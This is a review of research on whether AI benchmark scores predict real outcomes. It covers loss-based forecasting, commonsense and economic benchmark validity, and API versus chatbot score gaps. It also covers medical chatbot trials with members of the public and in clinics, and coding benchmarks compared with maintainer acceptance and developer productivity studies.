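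More compute usually raises the probability of the correct answer, but it tends to raise the probabilities of wrong answers too, presumably because better models learn what a plausible answer looks like. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.03 to 0.06 while that of a wrong one rises from 0.02 to 0.08, the loss falls but the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

The researchers tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and, for each question, correlated compute with the model's score. When the score was the log probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in a school science set. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the choices. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score did not restore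 it, because that score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Performance on some tasks does not improve smoothly as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from the experiments by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, accuracy fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to predict. Average accuracy can still be forecast well because irregularities in different tasks partly cancel out.

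The 39% should not be taken as a general rate, because it comes from one set of experiments and a task on which accuracy jumps suddenly counts as a failure even if the better model did better in the end. Lourie and colleagues also found that a task's behavior depended on the setup. Accuracy on a commonsense test rose and fell as loss improved in one project, but followed a clean trend in another that used more answer choices.

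The text researchers use to measure loss can also change which models look better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on questions about a conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good accuracy sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to get there sooner when it was measured on computer code.

### Forecasting methods in 2026

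Recent work has reduced the computation needed for the first step, predicting loss from compute. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that even the smallest models can be useful for forecasting, and that many researchers had concluded otherwise because training settings such as the learning rate were poorly tuned. In models with 4 to 34 million parameters, they found no usable pattern when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size. The pattern became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

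For the second step, they assume that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same text. The assumption comes from *LLMs on the Line*, in which Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that training data determine how loss on one set of text relates to loss on other text and tasks, while model size and architecture matter little. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. On each benchmark tested, models with 14 to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve relating loss to accuracy. Liu and colleagues' results are an exception, but the assumption is a reasonable working rule. Developers can mostly rely on loss to compare two designs trained on the same text, but they also need task results to compare two training texts.

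Averaging the loss over tokens also discards useful information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its early accuracy and its probabilities for individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the model's true later loss.

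They also tested two simpler versions of the network, one given only the early accuracies and the other also given the average token probabilities. The accuracy-only version made smaller errors than the other on eight of ten standard benchmarks, and the full version made smaller errors than both on all ten. Average loss may therefore add little once a developer has some early benchmark results.

Loss is an even poorer predictor for finished models from different developers, which differ in their training text and later training. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. Loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy. The researchers then gave each model worked solutions written by stronger models and recorded, for example, how often its top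 guess matched the next token. A single measure of this kind reached a correlation of 0.54, and a learned combination of 80 such measures reached 0.81 on benchmarks they had not used to fit it. But they had fitted it using many of the same models, so the method might do worse on a new model.

### Commonsense benchmarks

All these methods predict benchmark scores, which are useful to a buyer only if they predict something else. Predictive validity is how well a test's scores predict an outside result. Incremental validity is how much the scores improve a prediction that already uses other information. A commonsense benchmark could predict performance on many tasks only because larger models do better on all of them, and a buyer would then learn as much from the model's size.

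Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested both kinds of validity with 23 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters from six families. They used four popular benchmarks: WinoGrande (what a pronoun or other ambiguous expression refers to), HellaSwag (what happens next), Social IQA (how people react) and Physical IQA (how objects work). They also included a reworked version of each, meant to fix known flaws. They used tests of grammar, graduate-level science, and mathematics and logic as controls for general ability.

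The researchers tried to predict performance on eight other tasks. To test whether the benchmarks could predict results for unfamiliar models, they fitted a formula to five model families and applied it to the sixth, leaving out each family in turn. The last column of the table shows whether the formula that included the commonsense scores did better than guessing an average score.

| Criterion task | What the model has to work out | Items | Better than guessing the average? |
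|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a misinformed character believes | 192 | Yes |
| TRIP | Physical consequences of actions | 100 | Yes |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | Yes, modestly |
| Implicature | What a sentence implies | 121 | For macro F1 only |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is a request | 64 | For macro F1 only |
| TimeDial | A plausible time in a conversation | 60 | For accuracy only |
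| SARC7 | The type of sarcasm | 100 | No |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |

The benchmarks clearly improved predictions for two tasks. For False Beliefs, a formula with only model size and the control tests did worse than guessing the average (R² = −0.28). Adding commonsense scores raised R² to 0.48. For TRIP, the same addition raised R² from 0.04 to 0.45.

In a second test, the researchers removed from each set of rankings whatever model size, family and the control tests could predict, then correlated what was left. No correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of correlations tested. With only 23 models and so many controls, this analysis could easily have missed a real relationship, so it does not invalidate the results for False Beliefs and TRIP.

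The benchmarks were poor guides for choosing a model. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a criterion task by about six places on average, compared with about 7.7 if the 23 models were shuffled at random. Some correlations with Implicature were significantly negative, so models with better commonsense scores tended to do worse on it.

Reworking the benchmarks did not help either. The reworked WinoGrande correlated with False Beliefs at 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. The benchmarks' labels were also misleading, since benchmarks correlated less strongly with tasks that supposedly involved the same kind of reasoning than with tasks labeled with a different kind.

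The criterion tasks also have weaknesses. CEI has 31 items, so a model's accuracy on it has a standard error of up to nine percentage points, which would hide all but the largest differences. All eight tasks are multiple-choice tests, which Gevers and Daelemans scored in the same way as the benchmarks. This should have made prediction easier than it would be for a real application, so the poor results are stronger evidence against the predictors.

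### Two tests of economic benchmarks

Economic benchmarks imitate paid work, so they might seem more relevant to buyers. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether they measure anything a general score misses. Zhu analyzed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, using data from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Four of the twelve were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (multi-step work with tools).

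The structural test used factor analysis, which finds groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. The four economic benchmarks would form their own factor if models that did well on one also did well on the other three, by more than their general strength would explain. Zhu first removed the trend over time from each benchmark, because newer models tend to do better on everything. Zhu counted a factor only if it explained more variation than 95% of the corresponding factors in random data.

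Only one factor passed, so by this test the economic benchmarks are not distinct. The same was true before the adjustment for time, when the first factor accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks. The second accounted for only 0.91 benchmarks' worth, well short of the 1.57 needed to pass.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One prediction used the average of the eleven, and the other used three factors calculated from them. If a single general ability explained everything, the factors should not have helped. But they reduced the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations and raised the share of variance explained from 77% to 81%. Mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055).

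Zhu presents these as opposite conclusions and recommends that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid say which test it passed. The conclusions differ partly because the tests differ in sensitivity. With 96 configurations, a factor has to be large to pass the structural test, while the predictive test can detect a small improvement.

The predictive result is also weaker evidence for a separate economic ability than it first appears. Using three factors helped slightly more on the eight other benchmarks, with an average gain of 0.048, than on the four economic ones. The eleven predictors of each economic benchmark included the other three, so the test could not show whether academic scores alone would have been enough. The advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these were less accurate overall. The twelve benchmarks probably measure more than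 one thing, but these results don't tie the extra information to paid work. Neither test used an outside criterion, such as whether a company got more done with the higher-scoring model.

### The developer interface and the chatbot

Researchers usually send benchmark questions through an API, which developers use to connect a model to their own programs. Most people use a chatbot, which adds hidden instructions and other software around the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* compared the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. The researchers sent the same questions from nine benchmarks through both at nearly the same time, in new chats with memory turned off, and repeated each question five times.

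Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbots, and the difference ranged from 1.9 to 4.6 points across the seven systems. Some differences on single benchmarks were much larger, such as on WinoGrande, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API. The chatbots were also less consistent. Their answers to the same question on two runs were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the API.

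The order of the systems often changed too. On the BBQ bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost to it in the chatbot, 90.8% to 93.9%. The average rank correlation between API and chatbot results was 0.52. It was 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%. When scores are this close, random variation alone can change the ranking, so the low correlation on MMLU is not strong evidence that the chatbot software had an effect.

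Matching the visible settings did not close the accuracy gap between the API and the chatbots. When the researchers added publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions to their API requests, the API's answers became about as inconsistent as the chatbots', but the average absolute difference in accuracy fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. In a smaller test on two benchmarks, changing how randomly the model picked words had no significant effect on accuracy.

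The cause is therefore unknown. The companies do not reveal exactly which model version the chatbot uses, so some of the gap may come from different models. The study used standard test questions, each in a new chat. Ordinary conversations are longer and often draw on memory or web search, so the gap there could be larger or smaller.

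## Medical exam scores and the people who ask chatbots for advice

Large language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. An exam question includes the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, but someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the reply.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this matters by randomly assigning 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each participant judged up to two of ten medical scenarios, and the researchers collected 600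 responses per group.

### Conditions and courses of action

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The text also includes irrelevant details, such as what the student is studying. Participants chose one of five courses of action: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the correct answer to each. Every other answer counted as equally wrong, so choosing one level too urgent was scored the same as staying home.

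Participants also named the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors had read the scenarios and listed plausible diagnoses, which the researchers combined into one list per scenario. A response counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the list, allowing for misspellings. Wrong conditions carried no penalty, so this rule favors people and models that name more conditions.

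The researchers also gave the full scenarios and both questions directly to the models. The table compares these results with those from the conversations. The last row gives a 95% confidence interval for the average number of relevant conditions that participants named.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
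| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions named by participants | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. For participants using the models, these figures were below 34.5% and 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), or roughly 46% versus 33% of cases. The control group also named more of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right action, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

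In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Payne warns that asking a chatbot about symptoms "can be dangerous". Chatbot users and the control group chose the right action about equally often, so the trial doesn't show that asking a chatbot is more dangerous than searching the web. It does show that people's opinions of a chatbot can be misleading, since participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, although they had done no better.

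### Where the right answers were lost

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, about 26 percentage points less than when the models worked alone. Users' incomplete descriptions were part of the reason. In 16 of the 30 transcripts Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

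The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In another case, two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistency, but only one of the two had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. That missing detail may explain part of the difference.

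The larger loss, at least 34 points, came after a relevant condition had appeared in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they picked out the relevant suggestions barely better than chance. Command R+ users saw a relevant condition most often but named the fewest.

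On their own, the models chose the wrong action in almost 44% of cases, so even participants who reported every symptom and followed every recommendation would often have made the wrong choice.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

To check whether exam scores could have predicted these results, Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from licensing exams. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching questions with the participants' results. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the participants' answers were correct.

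Small question sets would have weakened any correlation. With only six questions on tinnitus, for example, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 16 points. The comparison is also mainly between topics. It shows that a model's good exam score on gallstones does not guarantee that people with gallstones will get useful help from it. Three models are too few to show whether a model with a higher exam score helps people more than one with a lower score.

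Tests with simulated patients include the conversation, but they overestimated how well people did. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, told to use everyday language and behave as if it had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for human participants. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right action either in all ten conversations or in none.

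For the choice of action, a regression of human accuracy on simulated accuracy gave slopes of 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means people did about 33 percentage points better on scenarios where the simulated patient always succeeded than where it always failed. That could help somewhat in finding the harder scenarios, but the margins of error were 0.25 to 0.38, and only the GPT-4o slope was clearly above zero. For naming conditions, all three slopes were zero or slightly negative. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated how well people would do and learned nothing about which conditions they would miss.

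### Limits of the trial

The participants earned £2.25 for reading about invented patients and were not ill themselves. It is hard to know which way this biased the results. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully, but might also be too frightened to do either. The written scenario also gave participants all the facts they needed, while real patients may not notice a symptom or may think it unimportant.

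The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may recognize without help, and the control group could use the NHS website, a good public source. Chatbots might compare better with the alternatives for rare diseases or in countries without such a site.

Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. These would probably do better when given the scenarios directly, but the researchers say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better or whether the gap would widen.

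### Chatbots that interview the user

Doctors ask questions because they don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot should do the same. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

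The researchers compared the lists with the diagnoses that 1,228 participants said they had received from a health professional. The four interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average than the user-led one. The professional's diagnosis was among the top five in 77.5% of cases when the chatbot used standard medical questions and in 72.1% when it chose its own, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants may have been diagnosed before the conversation, which could have affected how they described their symptoms, but random assignment should have spread these participants evenly across the versions.

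This is good evidence that better questions can recover information that users would otherwise leave out. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to users giving incomplete or misrepresented information. But more than half of the drop came after a relevant condition had already been mentioned in the conversation, so the information users gave probably wasn't the main cause. SymptomAI's accuracy figures measure the quality of the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not whether users understood the list or made better decisions with it.

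Google researchers and doctors in Boston tested another interviewing chatbot, AMIE, with 100 patients who had booked urgent care appointments (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). AMIE's suggestions included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. But clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the patients had already decided to see a doctor, which is the decision the Oxford participants found hard. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients were better off.

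*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot designed to prepare people for a medical visit with one given minimal instructions. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. People who used the visit-preparation chatbot more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than people who used the other one. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, so their answers can't show whether the visit itself went better.

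### Trials in clinics

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found clear benefits from PreA, a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and sent the specialist a report. In their trial of 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it, a reduction of 28.7%. The saving was about 24% when the time specialists spent reading the reports was included. Patients also found communication easier with PreA, rating it 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

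Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 for coordinating care, against 1.73 for the control reports, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Patients spent more time overall because they first talked to the chatbot for about three and a half minutes. Tao and colleagues found no detectable change in the decisions recorded in doctors' notes, which suggests that shorter consultations did not greatly alter care. The trial did not measure whether patients recovered sooner. Commenting on the trial, Basu (2026) notes that evidence from live care is still scarce and that the existing trials are narrow.

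A trial in Kenya did measure health. In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, worked with or without a language model that checked their notes and offered advice. Expert reviewers judged the assisted group's notes to be better, with 1.71 times the odds of containing an appropriate treatment plan and 1.74 times the odds of containing an appropriate diagnosis.

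Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The model may therefore have a modest benefit for patients, but the improvement in the notes is not enough to show that it does. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

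Good advice often went unused in this trial too. Reviewers examined 1,000 of the model's responses to problems it had flagged as serious and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Reviewers considered the clinician's decision to follow or reject the advice justified in 28.4%.

Doctors can also trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions with help from a model, without warning them that it was sometimes wrong. Their accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong.

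### Whether the gap has narrowed

Interviewing users has probably narrowed the part of the gap caused by incomplete descriptions. There is much less evidence about whether people now use the answers better, and newer models can still give poor advice about urgency even with a complete description. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions. According to the summary published by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, the feature recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

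*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated urgency and made major safety errors. Neither study involved members of the public, so neither can show how people would have acted on the advice.

There is some evidence that people make better decisions after using a different kind of tool, an AI platform for assessing symptoms. On the website 2 Minute Medicine, Cheng (2026) summarizes work by Cotte and colleagues in which patients were less uncertain after using the platform and used health services more appropriately.

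*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial registered by the Huazhong University of Science and Technology, is closer in design to the Oxford one. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, the researchers randomly assigned participants to use either DeepSeek or a search engine, and compared their answers with their initial unaided guesses. Bean and colleagues did not record initial guesses, so they could not tell how often a chatbot corrected a wrong decision or led someone to abandon a right one.

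## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

The best-known benchmarks for coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) score code by running it and checking the result. This automatic check makes code seem easier to score than medical advice, but software maintainers often reject changes that pass the tests, and passing tests does not show whether an agent saves its users time.

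### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems that developers had already solved in 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and ended with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers merged. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix and has to write its own change.

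A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the first set failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the change solves the issue. Tests in the second set passed both before and after, so they check whether the change breaks anything else. An issue counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the agent's score is the share of issues it resolves. The median task has 51 tests of the second kind, but about 60% of tasks have only one test that checks whether the issue is solved.

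Some of the original tests were unfair. One task was based on a report that a function ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, the agent's code had to display a warning with the exact wording the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for such problems. Three of them checked each task, and a serious objection from any one removed it. This excluded 68.3% of the screened tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

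Maintainers also consider whether a change fits the project's conventions, whether others can understand it, and whether it will cause problems for software that depends on theirs. *SWE-Gate* (2026) describes a case where a contributor's code resolved the issue but changed a public interface. A reviewer pointed out that this would break other programs and suggested adding an optional parameter instead. The *SWE-Gate* benchmark tests such requirements separately, and many repairs that passed the ordinary tests failed these additional ones.

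### Maintainers' decisions

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported how often maintainers would accept changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five models from 2024 and 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change.

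The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which suggests that their decisions are partly subjective. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If a model's changes both pass the tests and satisfy the maintainers on 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 34/68 = 50%. The benchmark scores needed no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

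The adjustment may be too small or too large. Some maintainers may have recognized the human changes, and those changes had already been reviewed once. Both factors would raise the 68% figure and make the agents look worse by comparison. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

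Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. The code was poorly written (wordy, for example, or inconsistent with the project's standards), it broke something elsewhere, or it did not properly fix the problem. Better instructions might prevent many of the quality complaints. The other two reasons are more damaging to the benchmark, because the tests should have caught those faults.

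The next table shows how many changes from each model passed the tests, out of about 95. It also gives METR's estimates of each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Changes that passed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
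| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The time horizons are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate. Still, they suggest the benchmark was a poor guide to small differences between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Most of the gain came from changes that worked but were badly written. GPT-5 scored almost as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was much worse.

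METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the evidence for this is much weaker. With a standard error of 5.5, the difference is significant only at the 10% level. It shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only models that had been the best available when released, which left out GPT-5. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the score.

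The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can normally revise a change after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It also does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first by both standards. That was the newest model in the study, so the gap may differ for current models.

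Acceptance by maintainers is also an imperfect criterion. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents wrote to make software faster. Nine gave no significant speedup or made the software slower. Of the 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the original code, so those tests could not have shown maintainers whether the change worked.

### Developers' time

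A developer can correct an agent's poor code, so a rejected change may still save time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) tested this with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

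Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Beforehand, they had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger time savings than the developers did. According to METR, the best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

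Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but more writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on issues they already knew well, where they presumably had less to gain from help. The researchers warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where even the AI tools available then might well have saved time.

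A larger follow-up started in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase). For the new recruits, they estimate a 4% cut (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

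These figures are unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The researchers had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. They think the true savings were probably larger, since the missing tasks were the ones developers expected AI to help with most. This inference is reasonable, although the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong.

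### Benchmark scores and programmers' speed

Neither trial compared models with different benchmark scores, but *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did. Its 243 participants, most of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve short programming tasks, either alone or with one of seven models. The models answered questions in a chat window or suggested code as participants typed. The researchers assigned people at random, except that they added the GPT-4o group later.

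People working without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with the weakest models, two versions of CodeLlama-7b, took about 10 seconds longer. Those with CodeLlama-34b, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o were between 60 and 78 seconds faster, but only the difference with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. None of the models significantly increased the number of tasks people finished.

Better benchmark scores tended to go with faster work, but not in proportion. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than that of CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and people worked 22.8% faster with it (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people worked only 8.3% faster with it (−11.2% to 24.6%). The intervals overlap a great deal, so the second gain could have been as large as the first. It is much less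 likely to have been four times as large, as it would be if speed rose in proportion to benchmark scores.

The type of task may explain part of the mismatch. Models seemed to save people time when they had to rearrange data (26.3%) or edit existing code (17.1%). But people with a model took 11.4% longer on the algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval itself.

Users' preferences predicted time savings less well than the benchmark did. People accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions as they typed, compared with 9% for CodeLlama-7b. They also rated the larger model less helpful, even though it was the only one of the two that saved them time. Some complained that its suggestions ignored the code they had already written. In the chat version, its replies took about twice as long to arrive.

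### Flawed tests

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for fixes to additional bugs that it did not describe.

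The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the 500 tasks, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organization, had estimated. A model that solved every fair task and no flawed one would therefore score about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because the answers were in its training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some issues or their original fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

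METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, so it may have overstated the gap between scores and acceptance if the tests fail good changes. It checked 27 issues and found only one where a valid change had failed the tests. The sample was small and not randomly chosen, but correcting for the error rate barely affected the results.

SWE-Bench Pro did not last long as a replacement. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). Engineers found that some tests were too strict and others were so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass.

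Stricter tests help, but they introduce some errors of their own. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 60 changes that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests but failed a stricter set, and 30 that passed both. After checking them by hand, the researchers judged eight of the 60 correct and three of the 30 wrong.

### Coding models in late 2026

Coding models have improved greatly since the 2025 trial. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

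Some newer benchmarks try to score acceptability directly. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The criteria are closer to a maintainer's judgment than hidden tests are, but a high score still only predicts what maintainers would accept. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

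Newer models seem to save more time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program that trains a language model run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it did not compare either model with working without AI.

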